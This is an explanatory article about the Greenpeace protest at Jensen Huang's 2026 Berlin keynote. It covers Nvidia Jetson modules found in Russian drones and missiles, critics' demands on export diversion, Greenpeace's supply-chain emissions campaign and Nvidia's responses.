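# The protest at Jensen Huang's Berlin keynote over Nvidia chips in Russian drones

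## The interruption in Berlin and what was asked

On 21 October 2026 a small group of Greenpeace activists interrupted a speech in Berlin by Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia. They held up a banner with the words "Nvidia, clean up your dirty business!", and one of them shouted questions at Huang about Nvidia chips in Russian drones and about environmental destruction. Huang asked the security staff to go easy on the protesters, promised to talk to them later and continued his speech.

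### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs computer chips and the software that runs on them. Its customers include the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Texas broadcaster KSAT, and the German news agency dpa-AFX calls it the most valuable company in the world. AI developers train and run their models in data centres that hold thousands of its chips. In June 2025, Nvidia's plans for Europe included more than 10,000 of these chips at a single site in Germany, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia calms fears and hypes Europe's impending AI future* (2025). Data centres of this size use a lot of electricity and water, which prompts much of the environmental criticism of Nvidia.

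The drones contain a different product, the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, cameras and drones from a family that starts at about $249. It comes as a module, a computer on a small circuit board that plugs into a larger carrier board. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Brutalnie przerwane show Nvidii*, places it between a hobbyist's single-board computer and a powerful AI accelerator, and lists start-ups, universities and research laboratories among its users. In a typical machine, a camera feeds pictures to the module, image-recognition software picks out objects, and the machine uses the result to steer. All of this can happen on board without a connection to a server, an ability that makers of industrial robots and makers of weapons both want.

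The two questions shouted in Berlin concerned opposite ends of Nvidia's product range. The question about environmental damage applies mainly to data-centre chips, including the factories that make them and the buildings that house them. The "Nvidia chips" in Russian drones are Jetson modules, and a drone needs only a small computer of this kind.

Export controls are laws that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. They are easiest to enforce against a maker or distributor that ships goods abroad under its own name, and harder to enforce once the goods have changed hands. Spider's Web describes how a module that a start-up or laboratory bought lawfully can pass through several brokers and resellers to a buyer the maker never intended to supply. This is called diversion. Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and dozens of other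 chip makers have the same problem. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson in Russia and cannot trace used ones.

The question was topical that autumn because of two reports from August. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, had reported that a Russian cruise missile, the S-71 "Monochrome", contained a Jetson Orin module. Another report had described an attack in which a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three Ukrainian civilians.

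### The keynote at the Tempodrom

Nvidia held GTC, its conference for developers, researchers and business customers, in Berlin for the first time from 20 to 22 October 2026. The conference took place at STATION-Berlin, but Huang gave the main speech in a separate auditorium, the Tempodrom. Nvidia had scheduled the speech for 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. on Wednesday the 21st. The Associated Press put the audience in the hall at about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists, and anyone else could watch a livestream without registering, according to Nvidia's *GTC Berlin 2026 Conference FAQs*. In *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*, Volker Rißka of the German technology site ComputerBase recalls that the organisers had to close the entrance to the conference venue for a while when the audience came over from the keynote.

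Berlin was the last stop on Huang's European tour, after London, Paris, Stockholm and Dublin, according to *Înconjurat de rațe-robot, șeful Nvidia a ținut să transmită Europei un mesaj*, a Romanian report from HotNews.ro that draws on Reuters and AFP. Two days before the speech, Huang shared a panel with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. At the conference, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called Nvidia a strong and reliable partner and added that Germany still wanted its own chip production in Europe.

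Huang had come to persuade Europe to build more AI computing capacity. The continent has about 5% of the world's total, compared with 75% in the United States, and Huang presented a ready-made data-centre unit, the DSX Pod, to speed up construction. He told the audience that Nvidia had put nearly $10 billion into European companies in the past year. Much of the speech dealt with what Nvidia calls physical AI, which is software that perceives the physical world and acts in it through robots and vehicles. The Jetson is part of this business, though none of the accounts of the speech mentions Huang discussing its use in weapons.

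The interruption came about 20 minutes in, while Huang was showing Nvidia's Vera Rubin data-centre hardware. Ana-Maria Stanciuc of The Next Web established the timing from the livestream in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (2026). Activists stood on their chairs and unrolled a large banner with the Greenpeace logo. They also used a small projector to display the same slogan on the stage.

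One of them called out to Huang across the auditorium. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang Nvidia GTC keynote disrupted by Greenpeace protest over chips* has the fullest record of the words. "Jensen, what about the technology that was found in Russian drones?" the protester asked, adding that these were Nvidia chips. "What are you doing about that?" The protester then asked, "What are you doing about the environmental destruction?"

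Security staff hurried towards the group. "It's okay, go easy," Huang told them. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics also recorded him saying, "Give her a chance. Everybody has a chance to say something." To the protesters he called, "I'll talk to you later." Staff took the banner away and led the group out of the hall. The audience gave some applause, though it is not clear for whom, and Huang responded, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," which most of the technology press later quoted. No single account has all four remarks, so their order here is partly a reconstruction.

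Huang then went back to data-centre designs, software for AI agents and a humanoid robot. During the interruption, he counted the question about drones among the important issues but did not address it further, and none of the reports mentions him returning to it before the end of the speech.

### Where the reports differ

The main events are undisputed. The banner, its slogan, the removal of the protesters and Huang's promise of a later talk each appear in reports from several newsrooms, and Rißka's article includes a colleague's photograph of the interruption. Coverage of what the protesters asked is less consistent.

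Livestream viewers could hear Huang, who wore a microphone, but could not make out the protesters. The Austrian magazine trend reported that the demands were unintelligible on the broadcast, and MarketWatch's *Heckler disrupts Nvidia CEO Huang's speech at Berlin conference* (2026) mentions a shout that the stream did not pick up. The Associated Press reported the gist of the banner and Huang's reply to the protesters, but did not mention a question. The German agency dpa-AFX described the protest as being about the environmental impact of AI data centres, without mentioning drones, Russia or weapons.

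The exact wording appears to come from Tom's Hardware, which worked from videos that people in the hall filmed and posted on X. Stanciuc quotes the question about drones from that article and credits it. Spider's Web attributes the same sentences, in Polish, to witnesses, but they match the English so closely that they probably have the same source. The number of articles that print the quotation is therefore a poor guide to how many people heard it.

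The subject of the question is better supported than its exact wording. Business Insider also reported that a protester had challenged Huang over Nvidia technology in Russian weapons and had criticised the company's effect on the environment, according to a Chinese summary of its article, 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026). DatacenterDynamics reported the words about environmental destruction. dpa-AFX did not mention Russian weapons, but this is weak evidence that the protester didn't either. A reporter who could not hear the shouting, or had only one sentence for it, could easily have supplied the complaint Greenpeace is best known for.

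There is also a small mismatch between the question and what the press made of it. The protester spoke of drones. Business Insider took this to be a reference to HUR's August statement, which concerned a cruise missile, and pointed out that HUR had not accused Nvidia of knowingly supplying Russia. Tom's Hardware linked the question to the missile and also to reports about AI-guided drones, which is closer to the words that the protester used. Only the protester could settle which report she had in mind, and no outlet seems to have interviewed or named her. (That it was a woman rests on Huang's "give her a chance".)

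Stanciuc, MarketWatch and Business Insider all put the interruption about 20 minutes into the keynote, and two of the three refer to the livestream, which has a running clock. Spider's Web puts it between ten and twenty minutes in, and Tom's Hardware "just minutes into" the address. If Huang started on time, the interruption came at around 11.20 in the morning.

Stanciuc found no mention of the protest in Nvidia's live blog. Rißka compared the published recording of the keynote with the photograph from the hall and reported that Nvidia had cut the protest at about the 22nd minute, when the screen shows the same background image as in the photograph. Rißka links the cut to a general reluctance at such events to discuss where the chips end up. That may be right, but a company might also cut an interruption simply because it plans to show the recording to customers. Because of the cut, anyone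 who wants to check the wording now has to rely on the attendees' videos and Greenpeace's own clip on Instagram.

### Greenpeace's statement and Huang's promise

Later the same day, Greenpeace International published a press release that credited the protest to activists from Greenpeace Germany and described the slogan as a reference to the "environmental and ethical impact" of the rush into AI (Greenpeace, 2026). Greenpeace Germany does not appear to have issued its own press release.

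The release is mostly about energy and money. In it, Benjamin Stephan, who campaigns on large technology companies for Greenpeace International, cited damaged water supplies and soil, electricity bills that rise as data centres spread, and the burden that chip manufacturing places on communities in East Asia. Greenpeace also warned of a financial bubble in AI investment. It wants Nvidia to pay for additional renewable energy and to extend its target of 100% renewable power from its own operations to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. Greenpeace had been making these demands for some time. In March, its American branch sent a truck with billboards around the arena in San Jose shortly before another Huang keynote (Greenpeace, 2026).

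Greenpeace does not mention Russia, Ukraine or drones in the release. Its last demand, the closest to the question from the hall, is for an independent audit of all Nvidia's distributors, subsidiaries and third-party vendors worldwide to ensure that nobody uses the company's products to violate human rights or builds them into military equipment.

This demand overlaps with the shouted question but is much broader. An audit of distributors and vendors would at least look in the right place, because Jetson modules pass through them on the way to unknown buyers. But Greenpeace did not distinguish between armies. Taken literally, its demand would keep Nvidia's products out of Ukrainian and German drones as well as Russian ones. This difference matters when the protest is cited as support for Ukraine's complaint against Nvidia, because the protester asked about a particular war and a particular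 set of finds, while her organisation's written demand objected to military use in general.

Greenpeace had paired climate with human rights in Germany before. In May 2026, twenty activists demonstrated in Hamburg against the "dirty business" of Amazon's cloud arm. Greenpeace (2026) objected that the cloud arm's customers included companies that harm the climate and others that endanger human rights. The Berlin slogan fits this pattern and could cover both questions the protester shouted.

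Nvidia had not answered Business Insider's request for comment when the outlet published its report. There is no public sign that Huang spoke to the protesters afterwards, though they may have talked privately. Greenpeace did not mention a conversation in its release, but it published that within hours of the speech, when there had hardly been time for one. Rißka did not mention a meeting either in an account of the protest that appeared four days later.

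## The case against Nvidia

The complaints about weapons and the environment come mostly from different critics. Ukrainian officials and US Senator Elizabeth Warren have pressed Nvidia over its chips in Russian drones and missiles. Greenpeace had campaigned for a year on the company's greenhouse gas emissions before its activists raised both issues in Berlin.

### Senator Warren's statement

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the senior minority-party member of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. In late August 2026 she responded to reports that Nvidia computers might be powering the Russian drones that had killed three Ukrainian civilians on 6 July. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Reports that NVIDIA's AI Computers Are Powering Moscow's AI Drones*, she said the allegations raised "serious questions about whether NVIDIA is taking necessary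 steps" to keep its technology from adversaries. She wanted Huang to testify before Congress, arguing that he had time for a hearing if he had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida club, and a trip to meet Xi Jinping. She also urged Congress to pass bipartisan bills on advanced technology.

Warren worded the allegation cautiously, using "may" and "reportedly". The Indian news agency IANS pointed out that she did not identify the computers, explain how they might have reached Russia or give details of the reports she relied on. She also did not define "necessary steps", which could mean the steps that the law requires or whatever it would take to keep the modules out of drones. A company with its export paperwork in order would meet the first standard, but it may be impossible for any company to meet the second. Much of the dispute between Nvidia and its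 critics is about which standard should apply.

A hearing could have shown how Nvidia checks its distributors, but Warren, as a member of the minority, could only ask for one. Huang then resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company until the board finds a successor, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Any testimony about current practice would now have to come from Kress or a colleague.

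Warren's concerns about military AI go beyond Russia. In July she had asked the US Defense Department and eight technology companies, including Nvidia, about contracts to use AI on classified military networks.

### What Ukraine asks of chip makers

Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, has made the most practical requests. In July 2026 Russia launched 496 drones and 74 missiles at Ukraine in one night and killed at least 25 people. Vlasiuk estimated that the weapons contained 35,000 foreign components. Most were civilian goods, or goods with both civilian and military uses, that intermediaries had diverted to Russia. In remarks quoted in *Kievul trage alarma*, by the Romanian outlet Digi24, he said that manufacturers whose parts keep turning up in such numbers should review their control systems, distribution channels and work with high-risk customers.

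Vlasiuk named Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD, Raspberry Pi and several other manufacturers, but not Nvidia, so his appeal covers Nvidia only by extension. Ukraine finds parts from the companies he addressed by the tens of thousands, whereas a drone needs only one Nvidia Jetson.

Vlasiuk said in the spring that Ukraine had passed on dozens and perhaps hundreds of serial numbers from recovered components since the start of the year to help manufacturers investigate, according to the Latvian LA.LV's *"Tas vairs pat nav smieklīgi!" Krievijas dronos atklātas jaunas Rietumu sastāvdaļas*. A manufacturer with good records can use a serial number to find the distributor that received the part, then ask who bought it. Vlasiuk expected results from companies that took the problem seriously and hinted at other consequences for the rest. He did not say which companies had received numbers, so it is unclear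 whether Nvidia has any.

Vlasiuk believes that this kind of pressure works, and cites the Dutch chip maker NXP as an example. In the spring, investigators examined newly recovered Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses in large numbers, and for the first time in a long while found no NXP parts. He was cautious about the finding then. Online.ua's *Western components of 2025 production contain Shaheds shot down over Ukraine* reported that on another occasion he called the near absence of Dutch components direct evidence of effective work with partners. But the Dutch case is weak evidence that a company can close the route to Russia, because NXP was on his list of manufacturers after the July attack. That list covered missiles and other drones as well as Shaheds, so the supply may have stopped for Shaheds only, or Russia may have found another seller.

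Vlasiuk wants more from governments than from companies. On 25 August he showed reporters in Kyiv foreign parts from Russian ballistic missiles and asked allied countries to all sanction the same Russian missile makers, restrict about 110 materials used in missile production, and tighten export licensing for sensitive electronics (Defense News, *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, 2026). Defense News counts Nvidia among the Western companies whose components Russia still obtains, and adds that Russian missile makers can replace a sanctioned intermediary almost as fast as governments can sanction it. This is one reason critics turn to the manufacturers, which are few and don't disappear and reopen under another name.

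President Volodymyr Zelensky took the argument furthest, in an interview with the American channel Newsmax in early December. Asked whether Nvidia was responsible for the deaths of civilians in attacks with weapons that contained its chips, he said it was if it could control the markets from which its chips reach Putin and keep them out of missiles and drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Якщо NVIDIA може зупинити потрапляння чипів до ракет РФ*. Asked whether Nvidia could stop Russia, he said yes, but did not explain how. He ended with a request, "if you can, please stop this". *Якщо можете, будь ласка, зупиніть це*, published by the Ukrainian site Головне в Україні, addressed the request to Huang as chief executive, more than three weeks after he had resigned.

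### The argument in steps

None of these critics has set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ukraine keeps finding Nvidia computers in Russian weapons.
2. Nvidia has known this since at least 2025.
3. Nvidia is rich enough to check who buys its modules.
4. A company that knows its product is helping to kill civilians, and can do something about it at a bearable cost, should do so even if the law does not oblige it to.

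It follows that Nvidia should do more than obey the letter of the law. The first three steps are factual, and evidence could disprove any of them. The fourth is moral, so someone could accept every Ukrainian find as genuine and still reject it.

The first step depends on repeated finds. One module in one drone could be a stray purchase, but a series of finds suggests that Russian weapons makers have a reliable supply. Critics can grant that Texas Instruments and Intel parts turn up far more often and still argue that a Jetson does a rarer job, because it can run the software that recognises a target.

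On the second step, Nvidia certainly knew about the finds by August, two months before the protest, because it answered questions about them from Tom's Hardware when that month's reports came out. Ukrainian reports of Jetson modules in Russian drones were already public in 2025. It would be surprising if nobody at Nvidia had seen them, but this is an inference from their being public. Earlier knowledge would strengthen the moral argument only in degree, because Nvidia would have had longer to act.

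Nvidia's revenue supports the claim about money. The company took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, more than double what it made a year earlier, according to Observer. Data-centre products brought in $89 billion of that, and everything else about $7 billion. Even an expensive system of checks on Jetson buyers would have little effect on the company's accounts.

But the critics' argument also requires that the checks work, and Nvidia's wealth does not show that they would. If most of Russia's modules come from second-hand sales, which Nvidia says it cannot trace, spending more on checks would achieve little. Zelensky's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition "if you can".

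UA.News' *Rosja zakupiła chipy firmy Nvidia za ponad 100 mln euro* reports that journalists from the Finnish broadcaster Yle traced more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products of all kinds to Russian buyers since the full-scale invasion. They found no direct sales by Nvidia. When they asked the company how it checks the final recipients of its goods, it did not answer. Its checks may still be thorough, but critics have a fair point that outsiders cannot tell.

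People who accept all the facts can still dispute the moral conclusion. One objection is that the blame belongs to the officers who launch the drones, the smugglers, and the governments that write and enforce the rules. They do share the blame, but Nvidia can be at fault too, and none of the critics claims that it alone is responsible. Another objection is that checks strict enough to stop a smuggler would also slow down the schools and start-ups that make up much of the Jetson's market, so the burden has to be "bearable" for them as well as for Nvidia. A third is that the same duty would fall on every chip maker whose parts Ukraine has found. Vlasiuk would agree, since he asks the same of all of them.

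Zelensky and Vlasiuk also ask for different things. Zelensky wants the chips to stop arriving, and holds Nvidia responsible if it could stop them and does not. Vlasiuk wants companies to investigate their sales, starting from the serial numbers. Greenpeace's demand for an audit of distributors, published on the day of the protest, is closer to Vlasiuk's. A duty to investigate is much easier to defend than a duty to stop the chips from arriving. The duty to investigate holds even if most of the modules turn out to be untraceable, because a company cannot know that before it has tried to trace them.

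### Greenpeace's climate campaign

Greenpeace's older complaint is about pollution from making Nvidia's products and, more recently, from using them. A company's Scope 1 greenhouse gas emissions come from fuel it burns itself, and its Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with its business, including those from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, so more than 99% of its reported emissions fall under Scope 3.

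In October 2025 Greenpeace East Asia graded ten large technology companies on their progress in cutting emissions. Nvidia came last for its supply chain. Greenpeace blamed weak climate commitments, too little information about suppliers and too little action to cut manufacturing emissions. Nvidia's F, which Greenpeace often cites, was a common grade. Seven of the ten companies got an F for their supply chains, and nine got one for supply-chain transparency, according to *Nvidia najgora u dekarbonizaciji lanca opskrbe umjetnom inteligencijom*, from the Croatian technology site Bug. Broadcom, another chip designer, had the lowest overall score. Apple got a B for its supply chain, which shows that a company that sells large amounts of hardware can do better.

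The San Jose protest of 16 March 2026 coincided with a second study, *Nvidia's Green Illusion*. Greenpeace (2026) described the billboards as carrying a message to Huang that his processors were overheating and "So is the planet", along with a choice between "Powering the Apocalypse" with fossil fuels and "Powering the Future" with wind and solar power. In a longer account of its case, Greenpeace put Nvidia's emissions for 2025 at 6.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. It estimated that suppliers, concentrated in East Asia, accounted for 87%. It also objected to Nvidia's work for the oil company Shell and the oilfield services company SLB.

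Greenpeace says in its press release that Nvidia's supply-chain emissions more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but it omits the smaller rise in total emissions. The Taiwanese report *綠色和平赴NVIDIA大會抗議地球過熱 籲勿依賴化石燃料* (吳, 2026) gives that rise as 93%. Both figures can be correct if suppliers' emissions grew faster than the rest.

On 28 May, activists met Huang outside a hotel in Taipei, where he was about to have dinner with suppliers. They gave him a 3D-printed model of a five-layer cake with the words "AI Needs Renewable Energy", a reference to his description of AI as a cake with energy as the bottom layer. Half of Nvidia's 20 largest hardware suppliers operate in Taiwan, where fossil fuels generate most of the electricity. Asked whether he could invest in renewable energy with them, Huang "replied positively" and signed the cake, according to Greenpeace. The Taipei Times (2026) reported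 his answer as an argument that AI helps boost green investment, which is a more general claim and does not commit Nvidia to spending anything.

Greenpeace wants Nvidia to extend its renewable power target to its suppliers because the present target covers only Nvidia's own operations, which produce less than 1% of its emissions. Greenpeace calculated from the suppliers' own disclosures that renewables provided only about 24% of the electricity at Nvidia's 20 largest manufacturing suppliers in East Asia. It also wants Nvidia to invest its own money in wind and solar projects in the region. Katrin Wu, who leads the supply-chain project at Greenpeace East Asia, argued that a company that can pay for the rapid expansion of AI can pay for this too.

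Nvidia's wealth translates much more directly into an ability to act here than in the argument about weapons. Nvidia knows who its suppliers are, signs contracts with them and is one of their most important customers. It can offer to help a chip factory pay for a solar farm. It has no comparable influence over a stranger who resells a used Jetson.

### The emissions figures and Nvidia's reply

In June 2026 Nvidia published its sustainability report for fiscal 2026, which ended in January. Greenpeace quotes two Scope 3 totals from the report, 3,638,432 tonnes for fiscal 2024 and 10,700,940 tonnes for fiscal 2026. As Greenpeace says, these emissions nearly tripled in two years. The 6.9 million tonnes for 2025 are about halfway between the two totals.

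Campaigners also cite a 725% rise since 2020 in emissions linked to Nvidia's chips. The figure comes from a September report that the climate analyst Ketan Joshi wrote for eight campaign groups, including Greenpeace International. Joshi also used Nvidia's own sustainability reports, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Las emisiones ligadas a los chips de Nvidia se disparan* (2026). Emissions rose by 9.4 million tonnes, from 1.3 million to 10.7 million, or about eight times the original amount, so the percentage agrees with the total that Greenpeace quotes. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because both analyses depend on what Nvidia reported, but the company would have to dispute its own figures to dispute the rise.

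Nvidia's annual revenue grew from about $61 billion in fiscal 2024 to $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Its emissions grew more slowly, so emissions per dollar of sales fell somewhat. The climate is still affected by the total, but the comparison suggests that emissions rose mainly because Nvidia sells far more hardware. Scope 3 figures also overlap with other companies' accounts. When a Taiwanese factory uses coal power to make an Nvidia chip, the same tonne of carbon dioxide is counted in the factory's Scope 2 and in Nvidia's Scope 3.

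Nvidia does not publish the emissions from the use of its chips, although its competitor AMD does, so Joshi (2026) estimates them in *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax*. The estimate is that chips Nvidia sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 caused between 4 and 21 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, depending on the source of the electricity. The high end is almost twice the supply-chain total, and Joshi compares the use of the chips to the climate impact of a state-owned Russian coal company. Joshi calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out cooling and other data-centre equipment, which could roughly double it. The top of the range is five times the bottom, which makes the comparison a weak basis for a headline but supports Joshi's main demand, that Nvidia publish the number.

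Nvidia did not respond to Joshi before the report came out. Its head of sustainability, Josh Parker, told the press that AI will reduce emissions in other industries by making them more energy-efficient. The company cited the International Energy Agency and the World Economic Forum to support this, according to 24 Канал's *Екологічний слід чипів Nvidia назвали співмірним із викидами російської вугільної компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Euronews report. Nvidia also argues that its chips are becoming more efficient, that AI improves weather forecasts and the running of power grids, and that data centres can use less electricity when demand is high. Against the last point, Joshi's report cites a Princeton study in which such flexible periods covered less than 1% of the year when many new data centres were being built.

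None of this contests the 10.7 million tonnes. Nvidia argues that savings elsewhere will outweigh them. Joshi considers the evidence for a net benefit weak, but acknowledges that estimates of AI's future effect differ. Nvidia may be right about the long run, but its answer does not address what Greenpeace asked for, because a more efficient power grid in one country does not change the source of electricity at a chip factory in Taiwan. Greenpeace found no sign in the sustainability report that Nvidia invests directly in renewable power for suppliers or contracts to buy it on their behalf.

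### Whether Greenpeace had raised Russian weapons before

Greenpeace's published campaign against Nvidia before Berlin was about the climate. Its statements from March, May and June 2026 do not mention weapons, and in Taipei its activists asked Huang in person about renewable energy. In September, *NVIDIA's greenwashing tactics and hidden emissions revealed in new research* (Greenpeace International, 2026) again presented the company as a climate problem, as did the German branch's *Nvidia und der KI-Boom* (Greenpeace, 2026). Li's *Green AI or greenwashing?* (2026) also discussed Nvidia and the climate three weeks before the keynote, when the August reports about the missile and the drone attack were already widely known. Greenpeace may have raised the drones with Nvidia privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

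Greenpeace Germany had already raised the subject of autonomous weapons in May, in its campaign against Amazon's cloud arm. It objected to the American defence company Anduril, which it said was using Amazon's servers to develop combat drones that pick their own targets. Its finance expert, Mauricio Vargas, argued that whoever provides the servers for such machines shares the guilt. taz's *Keine Öl-, Gas- und Waffenkonzerne* reported that Greenpeace had also drawn up an ethics policy for cloud companies, which would bar makers of autonomous weapons as customers, along with oil companies that plan to expand and firms that clear rainforest. Such a rule is easier to apply to cloud services than to Jetson modules, because a cloud company has a contract with its customer and can end it.

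The question about Russian drones was therefore probably an addition to an environmental campaign, by a branch of Greenpeace that already linked technology companies to autonomous weapons. The protester is unlikely to have improvised it, because Greenpeace's press release from the same day includes a demand to keep Nvidia products out of military equipment, which is absent from its earlier lists of demands. The late addition reflects Greenpeace's priorities but doesn't weaken the complaint, which Ukrainian officials and Warren had made before the protest.

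## Nvidia's defence and its actions since the protest

Nvidia had already answered the question about Russian drones before a protester shouted it in Berlin. In August 2026 the New York Times investigated the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, and Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that modules photographed in the recovered drones were Jetson Orins. A spokesperson also sent a short statement to other outlets. Tom's Hardware published it in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, and Benzinga received a nearly identical version by email.

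Nvidia said that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product, that it is not available in Russia, and that the company did not design it for military purposes. It said that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it cannot track its products once it has sold them. It also said it will take "appropriate action" if it determines that a customer is violating US export controls.

Nvidia did not dispute the finds or suggest that the modules were counterfeits. Its confirmation matters because most of the other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials. But a photograph can only identify the product, so outsiders still depend on the Ukrainian forensic team to establish which aircraft a module came from.

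### A consumer product that Nvidia does not sell in Russia

Nvidia said that its Jetson customers are students, developers and start-ups. Nvidia would learn little by demanding proof of the final use from each of them, since a smuggler can also claim to be buying for a robotics course. A computer that costs a few hundred dollars has far too many buyers for anyone to vet them as closely as a government vets an order of missiles.

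This is a good argument against vetting every buyer, but "consumer-grade" is a poor guide to what a module can do in a weapon. In electronics, the grade of a part usually refers to the heat, cold and vibration it can withstand, and for how long. The computer in a one-way attack drone has to last for only one flight, rather than for years as in a car, so a consumer product may be good enough, and its low price is an advantage.

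Students and start-ups are also only part of the market. When HUR took apart a V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself when it hits), it found the Jetson on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop. Companies like Leetop make these boards so that customers can build Jetsons into finished machines. Some of this trade is between businesses, which place larger orders and keep invoices and delivery addresses. Nvidia could check these buyers more closely without asking anything of students.

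Nvidia's claim that Jetsons "are not available in Russia" is doubtful if taken literally, since they have been found in Russian drones. Nvidia presumably meant that it does not sell Jetsons there, which is how Benzinga paraphrased the claim. This fits the reporting by Yle's journalists, who found no direct sales by the company.

That counts in Nvidia's favour, because a company that still had a sales office in Moscow would bear much more of the blame. But critics worry about sales outside Russia, and Nvidia's claim would remain true if a distributor in a third country sold a new module to a local firm that sent it to Russia the next day.

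### Designing for drones and designing for weapons

The Jetson is a computer with ordinary civilian uses in drones, such as inspecting power lines. Nvidia can therefore sell it for drones and truthfully say that it did not design a weapon.

The modules in the drones from Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so investigators could read their contents. According to Tom's Hardware, they found terrain images for navigation and code that specified which classes of object the drone had been trained to attack. Without these files, the module is the same computer that a student might buy. The military design came from whoever built the weapon, who had to supply the files along with the airframe and the explosive.

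However, the civilian and military tasks are very similar. Software that finds a propane tank for an inspector already does most of what an attacker would need to find one. The phrase "not designed for military purposes" describes Nvidia's intentions, but the company's main critics complain that it knows its modules are in Russian weapons, not that it wants them there. By August, Ukrainian investigators had linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons, so Nvidia no longer had to predict a military use.

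An advertisement showing a Jetson in a delivery drone or a crop sprayer would therefore not contradict Nvidia's claim. A version of the Jetson with features that only armies need would contradict it, as would a sales pitch to makers of loitering munitions. Even such a pitch would not connect Nvidia to Russia, because it might be to a Western arms company.

### Used modules and the limits of tracking

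Nvidia said that used Jetsons are available through many resellers. It did not say that the modules in the drones were second-hand, though its statement is easy to read that way, and it offered no evidence about where they had come from.

Second-hand supply is possible. A robotics start-up that closes down may have dozens of modules to sell, and later resellers may not know that the final buyer makes weapons.

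But Russia uses Jetsons in weapons that it builds in quantity. The V2U has been in combat since February 2025, and the Molniya, the type that struck Zaporizhzhia, is mass-produced. Factories generally need regular deliveries of identical parts, which are hard to get from start-ups' leftovers. This makes a supply of new modules plausible but does not prove it. Serial numbers that showed when the modules were made would be better evidence. A module made a few weeks before its drone crashed would be unlikely to have spent long in a university laboratory first.

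Nvidia's claim that it "cannot track products after they are sold" could mean that it cannot tell where a module is, or that it cannot find out who bought it. The claim is largely right about location. A module can report its position only if it has a connection and runs software that sends the report, and the owner can replace that software. Ukrainian air defence officials said that the drones in the Zaporizhzhia group emitted no radio traffic, so they could not have reported their position to Nvidia.

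Finding a module's first buyer requires no contact with the module, only the kind of serial-number search that Vlasiuk asks manufacturers to do. The search may trace only one or two sales, but it can still show whether the same distributor appears repeatedly. Nvidia did not say in its statement whether it had tried this with the modules it had identified for the New York Times.

Huang has since used a similar defence for data-centre chips, which are much more expensive and work in large installations. When the Senate Banking Committee asked about them on 3 December, he said that computers with Nvidia's chips had reached China from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If Nvidia loses track of those chips, it plausibly loses track of a $249 module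 too.

The same hearing gave reason for caution about Nvidia's assurances. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators reminded Huang of a November 2025 Bloomberg interview in which he said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He now told them that he believed smuggling was taking place. Nvidia's August statement about the Jetson is easier to defend now, because in it the company never denied that modules were reaching Russia.

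### What Nvidia did about Megaspeed

Nvidia did not define "appropriate action" or name a Jetson seller it had cut off, so the promise is hard to judge from the statement alone. Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed, a data-centre customer based in Singapore, gives some idea of what it can do when it suspects a buyer.

Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said in December 2026 that Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

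The Megaspeed case shows that Nvidia can stop selling to a large customer without proof of a violation. Obstruction of its inspections was enough. That is a lower threshold than in its August statement, which promised action if Nvidia determined that a customer was violating the law. Nvidia could apply the same standard to the Jetson by refusing to supply any distributor that will not explain where a suspicious batch went.

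The comparison is limited because Megaspeed had data centres that Nvidia could ask to inspect, while a Jetson distributor may have only an invoice to show. The promise also covers only customers. Someone who buys a used module from a stranger and sends it to Russia is not Nvidia's customer in any ordinary sense, so Nvidia has no contract to cancel. Nvidia has more influence over the first sale of a new module than over later sales, so its promise matters most if Russia is buying new modules. How far US law covers the later sales is a separate question.

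### Huang's resignation and return

Three weeks after the protest, Huang briefly left Nvidia, apparently over a matter related to China, not Russia. It gave no reason when it announced his resignation on 12 November, but reports of several affairs had preceded the announcement. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that one was with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and another was with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

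On 17 November, board chair Harvey Jones said on an earnings call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing Gizmodo). Six days later, the board reinstated him. President Trump had lobbied for his return. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board, but Trump told CNBC that its members were easy to convince once the share price had started to fall.

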